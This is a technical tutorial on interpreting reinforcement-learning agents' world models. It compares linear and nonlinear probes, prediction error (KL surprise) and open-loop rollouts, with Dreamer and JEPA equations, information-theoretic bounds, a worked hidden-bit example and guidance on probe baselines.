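# Reading an agent's world model: linear probes, nonlinear probes, prediction error and open-loop rollouts compared

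## World models, their internal states and the four readouts

A world model is the part of a learning system that represents the system's surroundings and predicts how they change, usually in response to an action. A robot or a game-playing program can use such a model to simulate a course of action before taking it. The model is a neural network whose internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers mostly use four methods to infer what the model represents from those numbers or from the model's predictions. Linear and nonlinear probes are small predictors that researchers train on the internal state. Prediction error measures how far the model's prediction was from what then happened. In an open-loop rollout, the model runs forward on its own predictions, and the researcher inspects the result.

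The term "world model" is used loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which have a dynamics function that a planner can run forward, from implicit ones, in which the predictive regularities are somewhere inside a larger network. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a world model approximates, with bounded error, the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next. A representation of the current state alone does not qualify. A probe on the current state gives evidence about that representation, while prediction errors and rollouts also give evidence about the rule.

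### Agents, observations and hidden states

At each time step $t$, an agent's environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ by a rule called its policy, and gets a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well things are going. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

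In CartPole, a standard small example, a cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged to it, and the agent has to swing the pole up and balance it by pushing the cart. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies a version whose full state is five numbers, which describe the cart's position, the pole's angle, and how fast each is changing. A single camera image shows the position and the angle but neither speed, since a falling pole can look identical to one at rest. If the camera is fixed, the cart can also slide out of the picture.

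This is partial observability: the observation does not determine the state. The formal name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a transition distribution $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, an observation distribution $\Omega(x_t \mid s_t)$, a reward function and the discount $\gamma$. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out the consequence. The best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or equivalently on the belief

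$$b_t = P(s_t \mid x_1, a_1, \ldots, x_t),$$

the probability of each possible state given that history. Computing the belief exactly costs too much in most environments, so deep reinforcement learning systems compress the history into a learned vector instead. That vector is the agent's memory, and it is what most probes examine.

An agent can need memory even when its full history leaves no uncertainty about the hidden state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trains agents on small hidden machines, one of which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent receives every symbol, so the full history determines whether the count is even or odd, but no single symbol does. An agent that keeps no running count therefore cannot know whether one more 1 will help or hurt.

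### One step of a recurrent state-space model

The design that recurs most often in this literature is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built it for an agent named PlaNet, and the Dreamer family of agents took it over. The third Dreamer, usually written DreamerV3, is the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration; among other things it collected diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations. A successor already exists, Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Researchers who open up world models still often choose DreamerV3, so its equations are the ones to know:

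$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
\text{reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

After the agent takes action $a_{t-1}$, the network $f$ combines the old recurrent state $h_{t-1}$, the old stochastic state $z_{t-1}$ and the action into a new recurrent state $h_t$. Before the model receives the next image, a small network uses $h_t$ alone to compute the prior, a probability distribution over the new stochastic state $z_t$. When the observation $x_t$ arrives, the encoder computes the posterior, a second distribution over $z_t$ that takes the image into account. The model draws $z_t$ from the posterior. The decoder then reconstructs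 the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, the reward head predicts the reward, and another head (left out above) predicts whether the episode continues.

$h_t$ reflects the image at $t-1$ and everything before it, but the image at $t$ enters only through $z_t$. A probe trained on $h_t$ therefore reads the model's prediction for time step $t$, while a probe trained on the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ also uses information from the image at $t$. The two probes can give different results for the same time step.

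The small DreamerV3 in *Reading the Room* (2026) has a 256-dimensional recurrent state and a stochastic state $z_t$ of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. A gated recurrent unit (GRU, a common type of recurrent network) updates the recurrent state at each time step. Written as zeros and ones, $z_t$ has 1,024 entries, of which 32 are ones.

PlaNet's experiments compared a state split into deterministic and stochastic parts with purely deterministic and purely stochastic versions, and found that good planning needed both parts. A purely deterministic recurrent network predicts only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely stochastic model has difficulty remembering anything for long because every step passes through a random draw. In the split state, the deterministic $h$ gives the model a reliable memory, and the sampled $z$ lets it represent several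 possible futures.

What ties the prior to the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the posterior puts weight on values that the prior treated as unlikely. With the natural logarithm its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. DreamerV3 uses it twice in training:

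$$
\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\Vert\, p)\bigr), \qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(p))\bigr).
$$

The operator sg, for "stop gradient", makes training treat its argument as a constant. The first term therefore trains the prior to predict the posterior. The second term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the posterior towards what the prior can predict, which penalizes unpredictable detail in the state. A separate loss for reconstruction, reward and continuation counteracts this by keeping the state informative.

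Two implementation choices affect the KL's use as a measure of surprise. Both loss terms are constant below one nat, so training does not push the divergence to zero on ordinary, well-predicted steps. Hafner and colleagues also mix one per cent of a uniform distribution into each categorical distribution, which keeps every probability above zero. With 32 values per variable, this caps the divergence at roughly 8 nats per variable.

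Dreamer's actor, which chooses actions, receives only $(h_t, z_t)$. Training the actor usually doesn't change the world model, but reward can still shape the state through the reward head. The experiments in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) prevent this during a pretraining phase by putting a stop gradient before the reward head, so what the state contains after that phase does not come from the task.

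Imagination takes one substitution. In place of the posterior sample, which requires an image, the model feeds its own prior sample back into the recurrence:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\hat z_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}),$$

and so on for as many steps as anyone cares to run. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second Dreamer, describes the prior as a guess at the posterior made without access to the current image; imagination is a chain of such guesses. Dreamer's actor learns from imagined sequences of this kind, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. To show what the chain looks like, the DreamerV3 team gave the model five images from an unseen video plus the full list of actions and had it predict the next 45 frames with no further images.

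Acting on the predicted state instead of the observation also works in a running agent. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) let an agent in a driving simulator do this when an observation looks too corrupted.

### Models without a pixel decoder, and agents without a predictor

A decoder that has to redraw every pixel spends capacity on wallpaper. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops it and predicts only the next representation. LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is the example that comes up most in recent comparisons. As Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LeWorldModel*, it has two components,

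$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t),$$

and its training loss is the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ plus one regulariser. Without the regulariser there is a trivial way to win: map every image to the same point, and the next point is perfectly predictable. The literature calls this collapse. LeWM's remedy, known as SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a bell curve, which a single repeated point certainly does. The model has about 15 million parameters, trains on recorded images and actions with no reward, and acts by planning: it searches for the action sequence whose predicted final embedding lies closest to the embedding of a goal image.

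A JEPA has no $h$, no sampled $z$, and no prior or posterior, so its "surprise" is a distance rather than a KL divergence. The encoder processes one frame at a time, while the predictor works on a short history of frames. Because a single frame doesn't show speed, speed is more likely to be found in the predictor's activations than in one frame's embedding. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, therefore read an object's position from the frame embedding of their JEPA models and its velocity from the predictor's state.

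Many designs fall in between. R2-Dreamer keeps the recurrent state and the sampled $z$ but replaces image reconstruction with a loss that aligns the state with the encoder's embedding. TD-MPC2 also omits reconstruction and relies on predicted reward and value to keep its state informative. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tests four models that cover recurrent and transformer dynamics, with and without a pixel decoder. Some readouts are unavailable on at least one of them.

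Of the four readouts, only the probes apply directly to a model-free recurrent agent. Such an agent maps its history to actions through a recurrent network and never predicts an observation, so it has no prior to compare with a posterior and nothing to roll forward. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) reported that the hidden states of agents trained only to estimate the value of actions carry information about the belief $b_t$. An indirect method uses behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals with a bounded failure rate, an algorithm can recover approximate transition probabilities by giving it either-or goals and recording which option it pursues. The proof assumes a fully observed environment, so it does not cover the CartPole-from-pixels case.

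The hidden state of such an agent may also represent something other than the environment, such as the agent's own behavior. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) points out that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for predicting the agent's next actions, and vice versa. For example, a policy network's hidden state might summarize what the policy is about to do without encoding the position of a block.

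Passive video predictors such as V-JEPA and VideoMAE, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos, are further from an agent's world model. In that form they take no actions and pursue no goal, so they are not agents and can't be used to predict what would happen if an agent acted differently. Some of the evidence below still comes from these models, because researchers have probed them and measured their prediction error in much the same way. That evidence is relevant to whether a network learns physics from prediction, but much less relevant to what an agent's model represents about the effects of its own actions.

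### The four readouts

Let $m_t$ be the internal vector the researcher chooses to read. This could be $h_t$ or $(h_t, z_t)$ in Dreamer, an embedding or a predictor activation in a JEPA, or the hidden state of a model-free agent. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on recorded episodes, and stores $m_t$ with a known quantity $y_t$, such as the pole's angle from the simulator.

A linear probe is a linear regression from one to the other, $\hat y_t = W m_t + b$. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises

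$$\sum_t \lVert y_t - W m_t - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights. The probes in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) are of exactly this kind, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and no hidden layer. When the quantity is a yes-or-no label, the probe becomes a logistic regression: it passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped function and returns a probability.

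A nonlinear probe replaces $W m_t + b$ with a more flexible function $g(m_t)$, usually a small neural network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and train a separate probe for each coordinate of the physical state.

The standard score for a numerical quantity is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

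where $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ignores its input and always answers with the average scores 0. There is no floor. When the team behind *Decision-Metric Alignment* removed SIGReg from LeWM and let the model collapse, the linear probe for the state fell from 0.90 to −6.14, far worse than guessing the average every time.

Probe scores are meaningful only on held-out data, meaning recordings that were not used to fit the probe. Each episode should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe trained on frame 50 and tested on frame 51 can score well by memory. Allchin holds out 30 per cent of episodes for testing, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider hold out 20 per cent. Even a high held-out score needs to be compared with a baseline, and it shows only that the quantity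 can be decoded, not that the model uses it.

Accuracy can mislead for yes-or-no labels. If 95 grasps in 100 succeed, a probe that always predicts success is 95 per cent accurate but never detects a failure. Many researchers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, 10 failed and 90 successful grasps form 900 pairs of one failure and one success. If the failed grasp has the higher failure score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scores average 0.5, and a value well below that means the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. AUROC works for any score that ranks cases, so it can also measure how well prediction error separates odd events from normal ones.

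Prediction error needs no probe and no labels. In a Dreamer-type model the natural version is the divergence that training already computes,

$$\text{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\bigr),$$

which is the quantity that Zollicoffer and colleagues use to spot failing sensors. In a JEPA it is the latent distance $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$. A model that predicts images allows an error in pixels, and one that assigns probabilities to observations allows the negative log-likelihood $-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t)$. It is easy to confuse the pixel version with reconstruction error. If the decoder works from the posterior sample, the model has already received the image, and any mismatch reflects what the state failed to store; only an image decoded from the prior sample tests a prediction.

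An open-loop rollout starts from one inferred state and applies the learned dynamics $F$ repeatedly,

$$\hat m_{t+k+1} = F(\hat m_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad \hat m_t = m_t,$$

with an action sequence that the researcher supplies and no new observation. Producing the rollout takes nothing more. Judging it takes a comparison, and the one that recurs below is latent rollout consistency (LRC), which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define as

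$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\bigl(m_{t+H},\ \hat m_{t+H}\bigr).$$

Here $m_{t+H}$ is the state the model infers after receiving the real observations up to time $t+H$, and $\hat m_{t+H}$ is the state it reaches by imagination under the same recorded actions. Both states come from the model, so comparing them requires no physical labels.

| Readout | Formula | Ground-truth labels | Later observation | Actions |
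|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $\hat y_t = W m_t + b$ | Yes, to fit and score it | No | None beyond those already in the state |
| Nonlinear probe | $\hat y_t = g(m_t)$ | Yes, to fit and score it | No | None beyond those already in the state |
| Prediction error | $\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$, latent or pixel distance, or $-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t)$ | No | Yes, the one just predicted | The action that led to it |
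| Open-loop rollout | $\hat m_{t+k+1} = F(\hat m_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$ | No | Only to score it | A whole sequence |

Researchers also combine readouts. *ContactGuard* (2026) rolls a frozen model forward under a robot arm's planned actions to just after the gripper should have closed, then applies a linear logistic probe to that imagined state to estimate whether the grasp will fail. *Reading the Room* trains a probe on $h_t$ to recognise steps with a high KL divergence, so the labels come from the model's own prediction errors and don't require the simulator.

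## What each readout can detect in principle

The four readouts use different inputs, which limit what each can detect no matter how good the model is or how carefully the researcher measures.

### Rollouts and information about the past

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells an observer about another. For a fact $Y$ and a state $M$ it is

$$I(Y;M) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid M),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ at the start, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows $M$. A fair yes-or-no question has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, which is one bit. The data processing inequality is the rule that computation can't increase mutual information: if $R$ depends on $Y$ only through $M$, then $I(Y;R) \le I(Y;M)$.

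Now let $Y$ be a fact about the past, say whether a signal light was green ten steps ago. A rollout is a function $R = G(m_t, a, \varepsilon)$ of the model's state, a sequence of actions $a$ and the random draws $\varepsilon$ that the model uses for sampling. If the researcher fixes the actions in advance and the draws are independent of the past, the light can affect the rollout only through $m_t$. The imagined future then holds no more information about the light than the state does, and it may hold less, because the transition can lose the color on the way. The same reasoning applies one stage earlier, since the model computes its state from what the agent saw and did:

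$$I(Y; R) \;\le\; I(Y; m_t) \;\le\; I(Y; x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}).$$

The argument holds only if $m_t$ is everything the rollout starts from. This is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ in a Dreamer-type model, or the whole window of recent embeddings in a JEPA.

The condition on actions is easier to break. Suppose a green light means that a door will open, and the agent walks forward when it sees the door open. If a researcher starts a rollout before the door opens and feeds in the recorded actions, the walk is a strong hint that the light was green. The rollout may then predict an open door even if the model's memory no longer holds any information about the color. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) showed in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that the same leak can spoil planning. If a model predicts only part of what the agent observes, the missing part confounds its predictions,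 because the policy used that part to choose the actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the game-playing system MuZero as an example, since it predicts from a starting observation and a list of actions without generating the observations in between. Recorded actions weaken the bound to $I(Y;R) \le I(Y; m_t, a)$, while a scripted action sequence restores the tighter bound.

Neither bound covers prediction error, which depends on an observation that arrives after the state. The state of a model that always gives a coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads contains no information about the next toss, yet the model's surprise will be 0.11 nats for heads and 2.30 for tails, so the surprise alone reveals the result. Surprise can therefore flag a camera that has just failed, which no probe on the earlier state could do, but a spike in surprise is weak evidence about what the state contained.

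### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader who can carry out any computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the encryption learns nothing about those plans from them.

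Their remedy is to name the reader. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and let $f[m]$ be the distribution over $Y$ that predictor $f$ gives after seeing $m$. The uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid M) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\bigl[-\ln f[m](y)\bigr],$$

and the usable information is how much seeing $M$ reduces it:

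$$I_{\mathcal V}(M \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid M).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear predictors that output a Gaussian with variance $1/2$, usable information equals the best $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$. The $R^2$ of a linear probe therefore estimates, up to that factor, the information usable by a fairly weak class of predictors. A nonlinear probe estimates the information usable by a stronger class, so the two probes can give very different results for the same state and both be correct.

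Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing can increase it. For example, deciphering a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets a person read the message. Similarly, a rollout can help a probe by turning information that is hard to read from the agent's state into an imagined scene where it is easy to read.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how easily researchers can misread such a gap as knowledge that the model fails to express. The main model, MDM, is not an agent. It turns a sentence into human movement by removing noise step by step, and at each step it computes an estimate of the finished motion from its own activations and the noisy input. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an $R^2$ of 0.838, against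 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate. But when Ghorbani tuned flexible probes for both, the estimate reached 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and giving a probe the layer as well as the estimate added nothing. The one clear exception was the fall rate of jumps, for which the layers added about 0.08 to the $R^2$ early in denoising.

How strong should the probe be, then? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe available. Any probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

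$$I(Y;M) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid M),$$

where $H_q$ is the average negative log-likelihood of probe $q$, and a better probe tightens the bound. A low score therefore never proves that the information is absent. The difficulty is that the same reasoning, pushed to its end, makes the state uninteresting: it can't contain more than the raw observations did, and a strong enough reader could have worked from those.

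To learn what the model itself could use, it is more helpful to give the probe the same architecture as the component that receives the state, as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes. For a linear output layer that means a linear probe, and for Dreamer's transition it would mean a probe similar to a GRU. In the language model BERT, a probe with the architecture of one of the model's attention heads recovered up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about a sentence's grammatical structure. However, none of BERT's trained heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled that structure, so even a probe with the right architecture only shows what a component could extract.

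We have some reason to expect linear codes where a model reads its own state linearly, and much less where it doesn't. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer whose nonlinear output head was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same states was only about 20 per cent accurate. Estimating mutual information directly, as *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* does for agents' memories, still involves choosing a reader, because the estimator there is itself a neural network that returns a lower bound.

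### Knowledge in the state and in the weights

A probe can only detect what varies across its dataset. If gravity is 9.8 m/s² in every episode, a probe can output 9.8 through its constant term and ignore the state. $R^2$ is then undefined because its denominator is zero, and the mutual information between gravity and the state is also zero. The model may still have learned gravity, since its transition weights can apply the same acceleration at every step without the value being stored in the state.

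A rollout can reveal such a constant. The researcher has the model simulate a falling object, fits a parabola to its height, and reads the acceleration from the curve. Ghorbani did this with generated jumps, fitting $c(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2$ to the height of the body's center of mass and taking $-2a_2$ as the gravity. For one version of the model, the median estimate was between 9.54 and 9.75 m/s² on a set of jumping prompts. Prediction error reveals the constant when the environment's value differs from the model's. In a simulator at half gravity, a ball dropped from rest is about 61 centimeters higher after half a second than a model with normal gravity in its weights would predict.

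Once gravity varies between episodes, a model that predicts well has to infer it from what it has seen and keep the result somewhere in its state. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, write the two kinds of knowledge as separate factors:

$$\hat p(x_{t+1} \mid q_t, C) = \sum_{e} \hat p(e \mid q_t, C)\; \hat p_e(x_{t+1} \mid q_t).$$

Here $q_t$ is the recent past, $C$ is a longer record of the same environment, and $e$ ranges over the environments seen in training. The model computes $\hat p(e \mid q_t, C)$, its estimate of the probability that it is in environment $e$, as it runs, so a probe may find it. The rules of each environment, $\hat p_e$, are in the weights. With only one training environment, the estimate is always 1, so there is no information about the environment's identity for the state to contain.

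Wang and colleagues' experiments with CartPole fit this account. A model trained only on the standard version, with gravity at 9.8, did not learn to adapt its predictions to context. A model trained on four versions, with different gravity, masses and pole lengths, learned to recognise those four but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on 8,000 widely varied versions adapted to new ones, but it needed more than ten steps of context to outperform the four-version model. In a related test on mazes, they shuffled some of the observations in the context. This hurt a model trained on 32,000 mazes more than one trained on 128, as expected if the 128-maze model relied more on its weights.

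*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (2026) describes a video model whose activations encode gravity. The model was trained on both low-gravity and high-gravity motion, and editing its activations produced the specified gravity in 61 of 64 held-out cases.

Even when a hidden variable varies, a probe that decodes it may not be reading something the model inferred. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, describe a grid world with a hidden wind. An agent drifts downwind as it moves, so after a while its position is evidence about the wind. They measure how much knowing the wind would improve a one-step prediction when the agent's state and action are already known. The improvement was 0.871 nats with all interior positions and winds weighted equally, but only 0.077 on the states that a randomly moving agent visited. Resetting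 the agent's position and direction every two steps raised it to 0.723. A probe that decodes the wind in such a world may be reading little more than the agent's position, and training the same probe on the position alone would test for this.

### A worked example: the hidden bit and the door

Suppose a model's state contains two units, $u$ and $v$, each either −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common. Their product $b = uv$ is a hidden bit. If $b = +1$, a door opens three steps later, and if $b = -1$, it stays shut, except that the door does the opposite in 5 per cent of episodes. The model has correctly learned this rule, including the exceptions' frequency.

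A linear probe trained by least squares has an $R^2$ of 0 here. The covariance between $u$ and $b$ is $\mathbb E[u \cdot uv] = \mathbb E[v] = 0$, and the same holds for $v$, so the probe's best prediction is always the average of $b$. A linear threshold can still reach 75 per cent accuracy. One such rule predicts $b = +1$ when $u + v > 1$ and $b = -1$ otherwise. It fails for only one of the four combinations, when both units are −1. Yet every weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because flipping the signs of both units reverses the sign of the sum but leaves $b$ unchanged.

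A nonlinear probe reads the bit perfectly by computing $|u + v| - 1$, which takes two hidden units. The usable information about the bit in $u$ and $v$ is therefore 0 nats for a logistic regression and 0.69 nats for a small network.

After three steps, the rollout gives an open-door probability of 0.95 or 0.05. A linear probe on that probability would have an $R^2$ of 1, because the transition has put the bit in a form that a linear probe can read. If the researcher sees only a single sampled door, open or shut, the linear $R^2$ is 0.81 and the mutual information with the bit drops from 0.69 to 0.49 nats. Sampling loses some of the Shannon information, but a linear probe can still use far more of it than before the rollout. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines a ratio for this kind of loss, the information in a model's output divided by the information in its state. In this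 example the ratio is 0.49/0.69, or 0.71.

Surprise gives no information about the bit for the first two steps, because nothing the agent observes depends on it yet. At the third step, surprise is $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ nats if the door behaves as predicted and $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ nats if it doesn't. These values are the same for both settings of the bit, so the researcher also needs to know whether the door opened to infer which setting the model had stored. An open door with a surprise of 0.05 means the state held +1, and one with a surprise of 3.00 means it held −1.

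In the next case, the transition is broken and predicts 0.5 for the door whatever the state contains. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a model that never stored the bit and so also predicts 0.5.

| Readout | Working model | Broken transition | Bit missing from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, $R^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear probe, $R^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout, probability of an open door | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
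| Surprise at the third step, in nats | 0.05 or 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average surprise at the third step, in nats | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Probes on the current state can't detect the break because they never run the transition, but a rollout shows it immediately. Average surprise rises by 0.49 nats, which equals the mutual information between the bit and the door. A single episode can mislead, because when the door behaves unexpectedly, the broken model's surprise is only 0.69 nats, compared with 3.00 for the working model. A correct model of a door that opens at random would also average 0.69 nats. Without a reference for how predictable the door is, a researcher can't tell from surprise whether the model is broken or the door is unpredictable.

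Open-loop rollouts and prediction error can't distinguish a broken transition from a bit missing from the state. Here only the nonlinear probe can, which is a reason to test the state and the dynamics separately, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do in their formal definition of a faithful world model. Trained models can fail in much the same way as the model with the broken transition. In Tan and colleagues' model, a linear probe could read an object's drag from the state almost perfectly, yet the model predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

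## Linear probes on the agent's state

Fitting a linear probe takes a single regression. Most of the work is in choosing the data and comparisons, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

### The procedure

The researcher first freezes the model, so that fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how changing the model can distort the result. On test cases outside the training range, linear probes on frozen networks recovered quantities such as the inverse-square force of gravity with correlations above 0.90. Adapting the network itself to predict these quantities could lower the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbital experiment, fine-tuning made the network stop using speed and radius, which change along an orbit, and rely on the constant masses instead.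 Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model has learned. In a supernova simulation, fully fine-tuned networks scored well even though the original networks had failed to learn the dynamics.

Next, the researcher collects states and labels. The number of episodes matters more than the number of steps. *SkyNet* (2026), for example, probes a card-playing agent on 44,179 decisions from only 150 games, and decisions within a game are far from independent.

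Splitting the data by whole episodes is sometimes not enough. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a logistic probe that predicts from a language-model agent's hidden state whether its run will fail. Some tasks are harder than others, so a probe could predict failure by identifying the task, without using any information specific to the run. The study therefore keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the split.

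Then comes the fit. Ridge regression has a direct solution. If the rows of $M$ are the stored states and $y$ holds the labels, both with their means subtracted, the weights are

$$w = (M^\top M + \lambda I)^{-1} M^\top y.$$

A state may have a thousand entries, so the probe fits noise if the penalty $\lambda$ is too small, but too large a penalty shrinks real signal. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validating again within each training fold, so the test data don't affect the choice. For a label with several classes, such as the state of a small machine, multinomial logistic regression replaces ridge regression.

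### Baselines and what they rule out

A raw score means little until the researcher has compared it with what a probe could achieve for less interesting reasons.

| Comparison | What it rules out as the source of a good score |
|---|---|
| Majority class, or the average for a numerical label | One label dominates the data |
| Shuffled labels | Chance, or overlap between training and test data |
| Untrained network of the same design | The architecture mixes its inputs in a way that a regression can exploit |
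| Raw current observation | The answer is already easy to read from the input |
| Time step, episode length and similar side information | The label merely correlates with something trivial |

For the majority class, Allchin uses a simple correction:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent state. A probe with 80 per cent accuracy has a recovered share of one half if the most frequent state makes up 60 per cent of the data, and of zero if it makes up 80 per cent.

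Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows how far from zero a score can stray by luck. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the shuffled probe as a yardstick and report each probe's error as a percentage of its error. (A related check, the control task, asks whether a probe is flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels, which is mostly a worry for nonlinear probes.)

Comparison with an untrained network is the check that most often makes a probe's result less impressive. The state of a recurrent network with random weights already contains a mixture of its recent inputs, and a regression can extract a good deal from it. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained small GRUs to predict reward in a task modelled on experiments with mice. An odor is followed by a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, but in one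 version 10 per cent of trials have no reward, so during a long wait it is uncertain whether one is still coming. The best possible belief about the hidden state is a list of 25 probabilities. A linear readout of the trained networks explained 61 and 67 per cent of the variance of these beliefs in the two versions of the task, compared with 38 and 41 per cent for the same networks before training. Training helped, but the untrained networks already reached about three fifths of each score.

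Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, found less of an advantage for trained networks over untrained ones. The model was a recurrent network that predicted the next observation in the game *Flappy Bird*, where each observation contained only distances to the nearest obstacles. When Zahorodnii added the error of linear probes for the bird's position, speed and angle to the training loss, other game variables also became more decodable than from an untrained network, which did not happen when the model was trained on prediction alone.

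The raw observation is the right baseline for testing whether the model has made a quantity easier for a linear probe to read. In Internò and colleagues' simulation of a turbulent gas, a linear probe on the raw fields predicted the internal energy with a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the best frozen network. In a test of memory, the baseline probe should receive only the current observation, because anything it can predict from that needs no memory. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* adds a baseline that uses only how long the run has lasted: the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

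### How the policy that gathers the data can inflate a score

Allchin's hidden machines can be used to measure another way that probes overstate what an agent has learned. Each machine is a finite automaton, with a handful of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol half the time, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, and it never observes the state. Because Allchin has the table, he can label every step with the true state and, by working backwards from the last step, calculate the best success rate that any agent could reach.

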